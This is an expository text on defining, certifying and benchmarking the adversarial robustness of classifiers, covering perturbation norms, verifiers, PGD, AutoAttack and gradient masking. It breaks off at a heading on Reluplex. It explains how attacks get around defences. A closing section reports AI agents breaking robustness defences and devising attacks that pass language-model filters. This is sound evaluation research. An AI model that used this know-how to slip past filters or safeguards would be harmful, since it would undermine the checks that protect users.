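# Defining, certifying and benchmarking adversarial robustness

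## Stating the property to be evaluated

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep answering correctly when someone alters its input. The subject grew out of computer security. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers had shown by 2004 that altered messages could get past simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found a way to construct such inputs that also worked on neural networks. The altered input often looks or sounds ordinary. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes a recording that people hear as "What is the time?" and that a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting".

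An adversarial example, or a counterexample in work on proofs, is an allowed change to an input that makes the model's answer wrong. The definition doesn't specify which changes are allowed, and much of what an evaluator can claim depends on which ones they allow.

### Scores, margins and distances

Most of this research deals with classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier takes the input as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If a photograph of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "fox", the margin is 0.9. The answer is correct while the margin is positive, so the attacker tries to push it to zero or lower.

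Evaluators measure the size of a change with a norm, which gives the distance between the original and altered lists of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each number is one of the levels 0 to 255, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any single number. An ℓ∞ radius of ε = 8/255 therefore lets all 3,072 numbers change at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction. Each number at least 8 levels from both ends of the scale can then take 17 values. This allows about 17 to the power 3,072 pictures, which is too many to test exhaustively.

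The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A shift of 8/255 in every one of the 3,072 numbers has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets the attacker shift every number by about 2.3 levels, or a single number by 127 levels if the rest stay unchanged. Radii in different norms are therefore not comparable, and a radius can be interpreted only if its norm and the scale of the inputs are given.

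### Local robustness

Write x for the original input, y for its correct class and fᵢ(x') for the score of class i at an altered input x'. The margin at x' is

m(x') = f_y(x') − max fᵢ(x'), with the maximum over all classes i other than y.

The perturbation set B(x, ε) contains every x' within distance ε of x. The network is locally robust at x if

m(x') > 0 for every x' in B(x, ε).

Equivalently, the smallest margin anywhere in the set must be above zero, which is the form that *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) expresses the same condition, as many tools do, by adding a layer to the network that subtracts every other class's score from the original class's score and requiring all these differences to stay positive.

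A common variant of the definition requires only that the answer at x' be the same as the answer at x, whether or not that answer is correct. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses this version. The two definitions differ only on inputs that the network misclassifies, where it can give the same wrong answer at x and at every point around it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for everything, which passes the "unchanged answer" test at every input and every radius but is useless. They add that an input which an attacker has already altered can also be certified, so a certificate on a deployed system's answer does not show whether the answer is correct. A benchmark with known labels avoids this problem if the evaluator counts only correct answers, which is worth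 checking for any reported figure.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

A toy network makes the definition concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes. The correct class always scores 2.5. The other class scores ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by 0. The margin is

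m = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The clean input is (0, 0), and its margin is 2.5. The perturbation set is the ℓ∞ box of radius ε, so x1 and x2 each range from −ε to ε. How large can the two ReLU terms get together?

- If both sums are positive, the terms add up to (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2ε.
- If only one is positive, the total is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, again at most 2ε.
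- If neither is positive, the total is 0.

The total therefore never exceeds 2ε, and the point (ε, 0) attains this bound. The smallest margin in the box is 2.5 − 2ε, so the network is robust if and only if ε < 1.25. At ε = 1, the smallest margin is 0.5. At ε = 1.5, the point (1.5, 0) has margin −0.5 and is a counterexample. At ε = 1.25, the smallest margin is 0, a tie that fails the strict inequality.

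### From one input to a test set

Local robustness concerns one input. To describe a model, evaluators average over a test set: the true robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of the n test inputs at which the model is locally robust,

R(ε) = (1/n) × (number of test inputs whose smallest margin over B(x, ε) is above 0).

An unaltered input belongs to its own perturbation set, so an input that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure. R(0) is plain accuracy, and R can only stay level or fall as ε grows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also lists another summary, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, which needs no radius fixed in advance.

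The average gives no certainty about an input outside the test set. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that robustness around a sample of inputs is used to estimate robustness everywhere, because verifiers for the global property do not scale to networks of the same size. No classifier that uses more than one class can satisfy the naive form of the global property, because inputs just beside the boundary between classes can't be robust. The global definition that Cullen and colleagues discuss therefore lets the model abstain there.

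The sample does support a statistical claim. Mangal and colleagues prove that the expected share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on the model's accuracy against any attacker who stays within the radius. The proof assumes that inputs with different true classes lie at least 2ε apart and that no allowed change alters the true class. The measured share differs from the expected one only by sampling error, which they bound with Hoeffding's inequality. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 randomly drawn test inputs and about 1.4 for 10,000.

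### Why there are two kinds of evidence

For most networks, nobody can compute R(ε) exactly. Its definition includes a condition on every x', which a single bad point can refute but no number of good points can establish. In the toy network at ε = 1.5, finding the point (1.5, 0) is enough to show that the condition fails. At ε = 1, a million sampled points would all pass, but the question would still be open without the argument by cases. Random sampling is also weak at finding failures that exist. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

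Attack programs search the perturbation set for a bad point on purpose. When an attack succeeds, the input is certainly not robust. When it fails, the input may be robust or the attack may have been too weak. The share of inputs that are correct and survive is the robust accuracy under attack, and it can only err on the high side. A verifier works from the opposite end and tries to prove that no bad point exists. Where it succeeds, the input is robust; where it gives up, nobody knows. The share of inputs that are correct and proven is the certified accuracy, and it can only err on the low side. Hence, for the same model, test inputs and perturbation set,

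certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack.

Suppose a model classifies 92 of 100 test inputs correctly, an attack breaks 31 of those, and a verifier proves that 48 of the remaining 61 are robust. The model's true robust accuracy on these inputs is between 48% and 61%. We can't tell from these numbers whether the other 13 inputs have counterexamples that the attack missed or are robust inputs that the verifier couldn't certify. Only a stronger attack or a sharper proof can narrow the gap. We therefore can't rank two models by comparing one's accuracy under attack with the other's certified accuracy.

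### Sound and complete

The lower half of the inequality holds only if the verifier can be trusted. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query in its class with a proof or a counterexample. Each property is easy to achieve without the other, since a program that never proves anything is sound, and one that answers "robust" to every query leaves none open.

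Most fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin and report a proof when that bound is positive. For the toy network, a crude verifier would bound each ReLU term separately by 2ε and conclude that the margin is at least 2.5 − 4ε. This bound is correct but positive only for ε below 0.625, so the verifier could not prove robustness for ε between 0.625 and 1.25, even though the network is robust there. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that branch and bound, which splits a query into cases and bounds each, can make such a method complete. Complete verification takes longer, however. It is NP-complete for neural networks, and Mangal and colleagues report that existing complete methods have difficulty scaling to modern networks.

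Readers of a tool's output should know how many answers it can give. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) models a verifier as a function with three values: 1 for proven, −1 for a counterexample, and 0 for inconclusive. Mangal and colleagues use only two values, and their 0 means either a counterexample or, for an incomplete method, a failure to decide. Counting those zeros as "not robust" overstates the model's weakness. Sign conventions also differ: *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reverses the sign of the worst-case margin, so an input counts as certified when the value is below zero.

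A robustness proof is sound only for the object it describes. Most definitions, including the ones above, describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed program uses rounded arithmetic.

### Choosing the norm and the radius

The ℓ∞ norm is the usual choice for images, in part because its perturbation set is a box with a lower and an upper bound for each input value. Programs that propagate bounds through a network layer by layer can start directly from this box. The ℓ2 norm treats all directions alike, which suits certificates based on adding Gaussian noise. The ℓ0 norm counts how many input values have changed, regardless of the size of each change. Carlini and colleagues suggest it for inputs made of binary features, where a small change has no meaning. An ℓ0 ball is awkward to verify because the attacker's choice of which values to change is combinatorial.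 *FocusBranch* (2026) divides the ball into smaller subproblems and encodes those it can't split further for an exact search.

The choice of norm can change whether a network counts as robust. In the toy network, the nearest failure is (1.25, 0), which lies on an axis, so the ℓ2 radius is also 1.25. Under ℓ0, with one changeable input and no limit on the size of the change, the same network fails because x1 = 2 gives a margin of −1.5.

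Carlini and colleagues suggest choosing the radius ε so that changes of that size should not alter the true class. This limits how large ε can be. If two inputs of different classes lie less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them belongs to both perturbation sets and would need two different labels, so no classifier can be robust at both inputs. Theory offers little guidance on choosing a radius below that limit. A fixed ε also does not correspond well to the limit of what people can see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a set of pictures at equal ℓ2 distance from one original, some almost indistinguishable from it and some plainly damaged. It is better to treat a radius as a test level. A proof at one radius covers all smaller radii but no larger ones, which is a reason to report results at several.

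### What the attacker wants and knows

Norm and radius fix what the attacker may change. A threat model adds what the attacker wants and knows.

An attacker may want any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The definition of local robustness covers the first case. For the second, the evaluator compares the correct class only with the attacker's target class, which gives a weaker property. In malware detection, the standard example, an attacker benefits from passing off a malicious program as harmless, but usually not from the reverse.

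NIST distinguishes attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know everything about the system, including its training data, while black-box attackers know little or nothing but may be able to send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. The definition of local robustness does not mention the attacker's knowledge. Its condition applies to every x', however an attacker might find it, so a proof holds regardless of what the attacker knows. Knowledge affects only the attack figure, because a less informed attacker usually finds fewer counterexamples and so leaves a looser upper bound.

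That is one argument for testing with full knowledge even when real attackers would have less. Carlini and colleagues give another, Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the design will leak. They accept a secret in a defence only if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker can't extract it through queries, as with new random numbers drawn for every input. They also ask attackers to keep to the stated rules. If a defence claims robustness up to an ℓ2 norm of 1.5, an adversarial example found under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 is useful research but doesn't refute the claim.

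### Sets other than norm balls

The definition allows input regions other than a ball. Verification in general means checking whether a condition on the outputs holds for every input in some region, and local robustness is one such property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a specification language that can express robustness over several boxes and safety constraints.

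Camera motion is a natural candidate for the perturbation to evaluate. When a camera tilts or moves, every pixel may change a lot while the scene stays the same. Gilmer and colleagues note that even shifting the whole picture by one pixel is subtle to the eye but large in any ℓp norm. For rotations, Mangal and colleagues describe defining the ball over the parameters instead of the pixels, so that the angle ranges over an interval and the perturbation set contains all the pictures those angles produce. Camera position can be treated the same way. An engineer can then compare a bound such as "up to two degrees of tilt" with the actual mounting. However, the proof depends on the formula that turns angles into pictures, and the resulting set is very thin, so it may leave out ordinary pixel noise.

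Nobody can write down a formula for some changes, such as weather or a different style of handwriting. For these, one can train a second network to produce the altered pictures from a few control numbers and let those numbers range over a small ball. This allows the property to cover realistic changes, but it has a drawback that Mangal and colleagues describe for the related idea of measuring similarity with a learned model. The set of altered pictures now depends on a network that may itself be wrong, and an attacker could fool both networks at once. The competition includes a benchmark named for distribution shift.

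Some properties need no original input. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers have long tested verifiers on small networks trained for it. Each network takes five numbers (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice. A typical rule covers a region of the input space: if the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing in, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". A pilot or regulator can read such a rule, and a proof of it covers every situation in the region, including those missing from any test set. Rules of this type depend on inputs that mean something individually. Pixels do not, and nobody knows how to write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on them.

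### Are small norm balls the right test?

Researchers within the field have sharply criticised the ℓp ball. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed well over fifty defence papers motivated by security and found that nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may alter it by at most ε. They then looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no original input to stay close to.

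Field evidence supports the same conclusion. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) obtained a month of logs from a commercial detector of phishing pages. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain, and two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. Of these, 25 had an altered company name in the logo, 23 had a blurred logo and 20 used cropping. NIST summarises the study and concludes that the attackers did not use optimisation, but Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that they could not claim this with certainty. Their sample also excludes any page altered so well that the detector confidently passed it. Cropping a logo is not a small ℓ∞ change, however, and NIST's other cases are no subtler. They include more than 80,000 attempts in half a year to fool an identity-checking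 service with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

There are two complaints here. The first is that real attackers lack the access needed to compute gradients (the slopes that tell which way to alter each input value). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this complaint to systems that detect intrusions in network traffic, and concludes that resource-intensive defences bring little benefit there. The complaint has some force against attack-based testing, but not against a proof, which rules out a successful attack at every point in the set, however the attacker might reach it. The second complaint is that real attackers use inputs outside the set, which a proof does not cover. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "certified" will lead operators to drop other protections against such inputs, such as rotated images.

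Defenders of the norm ball mostly concede that it doesn't match realistic attacks. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited" but keep it as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, even though robustness inside it doesn't imply robustness to them. Mangal and colleagues add that a general notion of "looks the same to a person" may be impossible to state formally, whereas anyone can check a distance. They also cite experiments in which training for ℓp robustness improved robustness to other changes. Some evaluators have no attacker in mind. For sensor noise, for example, a small box around each reading is a fair description of the problem, and Gilmer and colleagues explicitly limit their criticism to work that claims a security benefit.

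The argument from a minimum requirement works only when the real attacker can reach every point in the ball, a condition that its proponents tend to leave implicit. Somebody who uploads pictures to a website can set each pixel at will, so a counterexample 8 levels away is a picture that this person could send, and it counts as a failure of the model. The features of network traffic, however, constrain one another, and NIST cites two studies in which attacks designed for inputs whose features vary independently produced examples that no real traffic could match. A ball around a traffic record contains many such impossible records, and a counterexample among them may be harmless. The evaluator therefore has to check whether a counterexample can occur before counting it against the model.

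## Searching for counterexamples with attacks

An attack program searches the perturbation set for a point where the margin is zero or negative. The strongest attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which measure how fast a chosen quantity changes as each input number increases. Standard machine-learning software can already compute these, because training uses the same calculation for the network's weights.

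The attacker chooses a quantity to increase and follows its gradient in steps, returning to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. The attacker then repeats the search from random starting points and adapts the attack to the defence.

### Choosing a loss

Researchers call the quantity to increase a loss. It should be high where the model answers wrongly. The margin with its sign reversed is an obvious candidate, since it reaches zero exactly where the answer stops being correct. Most attacks have used the cross-entropy loss, which training usually minimises. With z_y for the score of the correct class and z_j for the score of class j, it is

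CE = −z_y + log(sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j).

This equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how cross-entropy can fail. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, so the counterexamples stay the same. But for the cat picture with scores 4.1, 3.2 and 0.5, the probability of "dog" becomes about exp(−900), which a computer rounds to zero. The slopes of the loss also round to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published model that classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Almost all the slopes were zero, and dividing the model's scores by a constant made the attack work much better.

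They propose a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For the cat picture this is −0.9/3.6 = −0.25, with or without the factor of 1,000. The formula needs at least three classes.

### One step and many steps

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method. It moves every input number by the full radius, in whichever direction raises the loss:

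x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Here ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss at input x with correct class y, and "sign" turns each component into +1, −1 or 0. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other point in the ℓ∞ box would have a higher loss.

The method works because many tiny effects add up. Suppose changing any one of the 3,072 numbers in the cat picture from 0 to 1 shifts the margin by only 0.01. Changing one number by 8/255 then moves the margin by about 0.0003. Changing all of them by 8/255, each in the direction that lowers the margin, reduces it by about 0.96, which is more than the picture's original margin of 0.9.

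Real networks are not exactly linear, so the slopes at x may be wrong a short distance away. Carlini and colleagues point out in their 2019 guidelines that the sign method was meant to show how close to linear networks are, not to be a strong test. Many defences stop it almost completely but still fail against other attacks.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

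x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ).

The starting point x⁽⁰⁾ is the original input or a random point in the perturbation set, and α is the step size. P is the projection, which replaces a point outside the perturbation set with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball, the projection moves any number that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and any number outside the range 0 to 1 back to the nearest end of that range. For an ℓ2 ball, the attack follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shortens any total change longer than ε to length ε.

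An attack program should return the best point it found during its search, which popular attack libraries have not always done. It should also run for enough steps. At a radius of 8/255 on ordinary image datasets, Carlini and colleagues expect a gradient attack to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps, though they also cite a case that took a million. They add that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000.

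### The example network at ε = 1.5

The toy network has the margin m = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), and at ε = 1.5 its counterexamples include (1.5, 0). PGD finds a counterexample from some starting points but not from others.

Take the reversed margin as the loss. (With two classes, cross-entropy gives the same signs.) The two diagonals cut the box into four equal triangles, and inside each one the slopes are constant:

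| Part of the box | ReLUs above zero | Margin | Direction of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | both | 2.5 − 2·x1 | (+1, 0) |
| Top | first only | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | (+1, +1) |
| Bottom | second only | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | (+1, −1) |
| Left | neither | 2.5 | (0, 0) |

Suppose the attack starts at (0.3, −0.9), in the bottom triangle, where the margin is 1.3, and uses a step size of 0.5. The first step leads to (0.8, −1.4), where the margin is 0.3. The second leads to (1.3, −1.9), which is outside the box, so the projection moves it to (1.3, −1.5). The margin there is −0.3, so the attack has found a counterexample in two steps.

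If the program starts at the clean input (0, 0), both ReLUs receive exactly 0, where the function has a kink and therefore no single slope. Software usually sets the slope there to 0. Every slope of the loss is then zero, so the program stays at (0, 0), with margin 2.5, however many steps it takes. It reports that it found no counterexample, even though the margin falls at a rate of 2 as soon as x1 rises above zero. The one-step method fails in the same way.

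A random start usually avoids this. Six steps of 0.5 reach a counterexample from any start in the right, top or bottom triangle, but the attack can't move from the left triangle, where both ReLUs are off. The left triangle is a quarter of the box, so one random start succeeds with probability 3/4. Five independent starts all fail with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

We know this figure only because we worked out the whole network by hand. If the flat part covered 99.9% of the box, five starts would succeed about 0.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the evaluator would see five failures, just as on a robust network. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that found ten or more random starts effective. Using that many is sensible, but it doesn't give a confidence level for a model whose flat regions nobody has measured.

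### AutoAttack

A PGD result depends on the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of starts. The designers of a defence usually choose these settings themselves, and a poor choice makes their defence look more robust. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning for each new defence, and designed AutoAttack to provide one.

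Their first change was to automate the step size, so the user sets only the total number of steps. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box, and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. In a 100-step run, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was unchanged there. Each step also carries over part of the previous one.

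AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD on a targeted version of DLR, which pushes the input towards one particular wrong class. The program runs it for nine target classes, with 100 steps each.
- FAB, which also uses gradients but searches for the nearest point across a class boundary instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius. It too runs for nine target classes.
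- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at least as tight as the one from the best single attack. If one attack breaks 30 of 100 inputs and another breaks 25, together they may break anywhere from 30 to 55. The attacks were also chosen to differ from one another. The first three rely on gradients, so they may all fail when a model's gradients are uninformative. Square Attack doesn't use gradients and may still succeed.

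Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. Most of the gain over PGD came from the choice of loss. On 43 models, the average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most successful PGD variant with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with DLR.

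AutoAttack became the basis of the RobustBench leaderboard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) later described a program that automatically chooses attacks from AutoAttack's components and combines them into an ensemble. Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimal test for a new defence. Its settings are public and fixed, and a defence can interfere with the attacks under all of these settings without removing any counterexamples.

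### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are useless for finding counterexamples that exist. The toy network at (0, 0) is a small example. A designer can cause gradient masking unintentionally, and the result looks just like robustness because PGD fails and accuracy under attack stays high.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence's design causes masking and how an attacker can get around each. Some defences contain an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs the operation normally to compute the scores but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the slopes. If the operation barely changes its input, as in noise removal, an approximation that returns the input unchanged is good enough. Defences that add randomness give a different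 slope on every run, so the attacker averages over many runs. Defences that pass the input through a long loop of computation can make the slopes vanish or explode. The attacker avoids differentiating through the loop by rewriting the search in other variables.

Athalye and colleagues then tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Under the new attacks, within the limits that each paper had set, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy, one to 5% and one to 9%. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. The researchers count it as partly broken, because an attack on its underlying principle brings accuracy to 0% and only imperfections in the actual program got in the way. (Some of the papers combined their defence with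 training on adversarial examples, which these figures leave out.)

The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on counterexamples that an attack found. The better known one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in it.

The sample is small and comes from one conference, but these papers had passed peer review, and most had reported results against gradient attacks. Refuting them also took considerable work. Carlini and colleagues report that the team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

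### Adapting the attack to the defence

Each of these remedies began with someone reading the defence and asking why the standard attack failed. The result is an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of an evaluation because every existing attack was developed and tuned against earlier defences. When an existing attack fails against a new defence, that may only mean that the attack's settings don't suit the defence.

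Evaluators often attack a simplified model without noticing. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that compresses each picture as a JPEG before classifying it. Its evaluators computed their attack on the network without the compression, then tried the resulting pictures on the full system. Failure there shows little about the defence's robustness, because the search didn't account for the compression. The same happens with a defence that adds a detector to reject suspicious inputs. An adaptive attacker includes the detector in the loss, so that the search looks for a picture that fools both the classifier and the detector.

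The 2019 guidelines didn't end the problem. Pintor and colleagues cite a 2020 re-evaluation by Florian Tramèr and others, which found that thirteen defences published after the guidelines were again less robust than reported. Pintor and colleagues also discuss two evaluations that ran PGD for only 7 and 10 steps. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, describes a tool for detecting masked gradients before running computationally intensive attacks, and cites more recent cases. In 2025 work on diffusion purification, a defence that cleans each input with an image generator before classification, robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. Another 2025 paper found gradient masking in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, under certain settings.

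### Checks on an attack that fails

Some faults in an attack leave visible traces, because certain results are impossible if the attack works. An attacker who may change more should never succeed less often, for example. The main checks in the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues are these:

| Check | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the one-step method with PGD | The single step breaks more inputs | PGD gets stuck or contains a mistake |
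| Double the number of steps | More inputs break | The attack had not converged |
| Raise the radius | Accuracy under attack doesn't fall | Something other than the radius stops the attack |
| Remove the limit on the change | Some inputs survive | The attack is faulty, since an unlimited attacker can always swap in another picture |
| Run an attack without gradients | It breaks inputs that PGD can't | Gradient masking |
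| Attack a similar undefended model, then try the results on the defended one | They break inputs that PGD can't | Gradient masking |
| Try 10,000 or more random changes per input | Some break inputs that survived PGD | PGD misses easy counterexamples |
| Fix the random numbers of a randomised defence | The attack still fails | The attack is at fault, whatever the randomness adds |
| Remove the defence and attack what is left | The attack still fails | A part not meant for security blocks the attack |

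An extreme version of the third check uses an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker can then turn any picture plain grey, so if a model still appears to do better than guessing, the attack is broken. Evaluators should also compare attacks input by input, because two attacks with the same average success rate can break different inputs. If only the gradient-free attack breaks certain inputs, even a few, this is a sign of masking that the averages hide.

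The toy network shows that no single check is enough. Suppose an evaluator runs PGD from (0, 0) at ε = 1.5 with no random start. The one-step method fails too, so the attack passes the first check. Doubling the number of steps changes nothing, so the attack appears to have converged. The evaluator can detect the fault by raising the radius to 100, where the attack still fails. Trying random changes would also reveal it, because about 9% of the box consists of counterexamples. Random changes work well with only two inputs, but a picture with thousands of numbers may have counterexamples in a far smaller share of its box.

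Pintor and colleagues developed automatic checks for six such signs. One detects when the gradient at an input is exactly zero or its calculation returns an error, and would flag the toy network immediately. Another compares the best loss at the end of the run with the best loss ten steps earlier to see whether the attack was still improving. They suggest testing the gradients on a small sample first, since a full attack with useless gradients wastes computing time.

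Passing every check is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences probably pass them all. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise the habit of treating the 2018 study's five signs of masking as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject noise into the network, and conclude that the signs don't cover every case.

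A failed attack shows only that one program, with particular settings, found no counterexample. The measured accuracy is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it may be too high to be useful. If (0, 0) were the whole test set, PGD from the clean input would give a robust accuracy of 100% at ε = 1.5, when the true figure is 0%. A failure is stronger evidence of robustness if the same attack defeats the model with its defence removed, and older defences of the same type, because those successes show at least that the attack can work. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the model on the altered input and measuring its distance from the clean one.

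### Adaptive attacks by AI agents

Adaptive evaluation takes expert time, and few people do it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Researchers have since tried to automate this work with AI agents, which are language models that can read files, write code and run it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can break defences. To build the benchmark, the team searched 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code, and tried to run each one. Most would not run after a few hours of work, often because they needed outdated software. Code from 46 papers did run, giving 51 implementations. The team added 24 more from a self-study course, where the code is short and written to be easy to analyse. The agent receives a defence's code, a radius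 and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of the pictures. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on them is below half its normal accuracy. This makes scoring automatic, but it measures a large drop in accuracy rather than whether the defence's claim was false, so a defence whose paper correctly reported 40% robust accuracy could count as broken.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the 51 real implementations. The team then built an agent that runs the model, makes it differentiable, tries the one-step method, and extends that to many steps. With the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Running it cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

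Results had improved by the time the paper appeared at a conference in July. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and that several agents together broke 87% and 37%. Opus 4 was hardly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises, but it broke more than twice as many real defences. An evaluator who had tested only with exercises would have missed most of this progress. Several generations of language models have appeared since, so these rates only show what was possible in mid-2025.

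Published attacks on some of the benchmark's defences may have been in the language models' training data. The researchers doubt that this inflated the March results much, because giving the agent the attack paper hardly helped it. They also caution that a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't prove a defence is ineffective, since they may have run a simplified version of it or chosen poor settings.

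In 2026 the same idea spread to attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents started from more than 30 known attack methods and devised stronger ones. The paper proposes such a search as the minimum standard for testing a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that one filter blocked every attack in a fixed set but let through 28.0% of attacks adapted to it.

When an agent fails, the evaluator has to find out at which stage. In the March experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and completed a working one-step attack on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. The 20 defences it couldn't get to run in that form survived because of their software. No model broke any of the 16 that used an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. A report could accurately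 say that those 16 withstood an AI attacker, even though nobody had yet searched their perturbation sets.

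## Proving robustness around one input

Most verifiers try either to find a point in the perturbation set where the margin is zero or negative, or to prove that there is none. Such a proof shows that the margin is positive everywhere in the set.

ReLUs make the question hard. The rest of a typical classifier is linear, and linear programming quickly finds the smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints. A ReLU has two linear pieces, one for when its input is positive (active) and one for when it isn't (inactive). If we fix the state of every ReLU, the whole network becomes linear and a single linear program settles that case. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs, so a practical verifier has to avoid going through most of them.

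In the toy network, the two ReLUs have inputs h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 and outputs r1 and r2. The margin is m = 2.5 − r1 − r2. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so there are only four combinations.

### Reluplex

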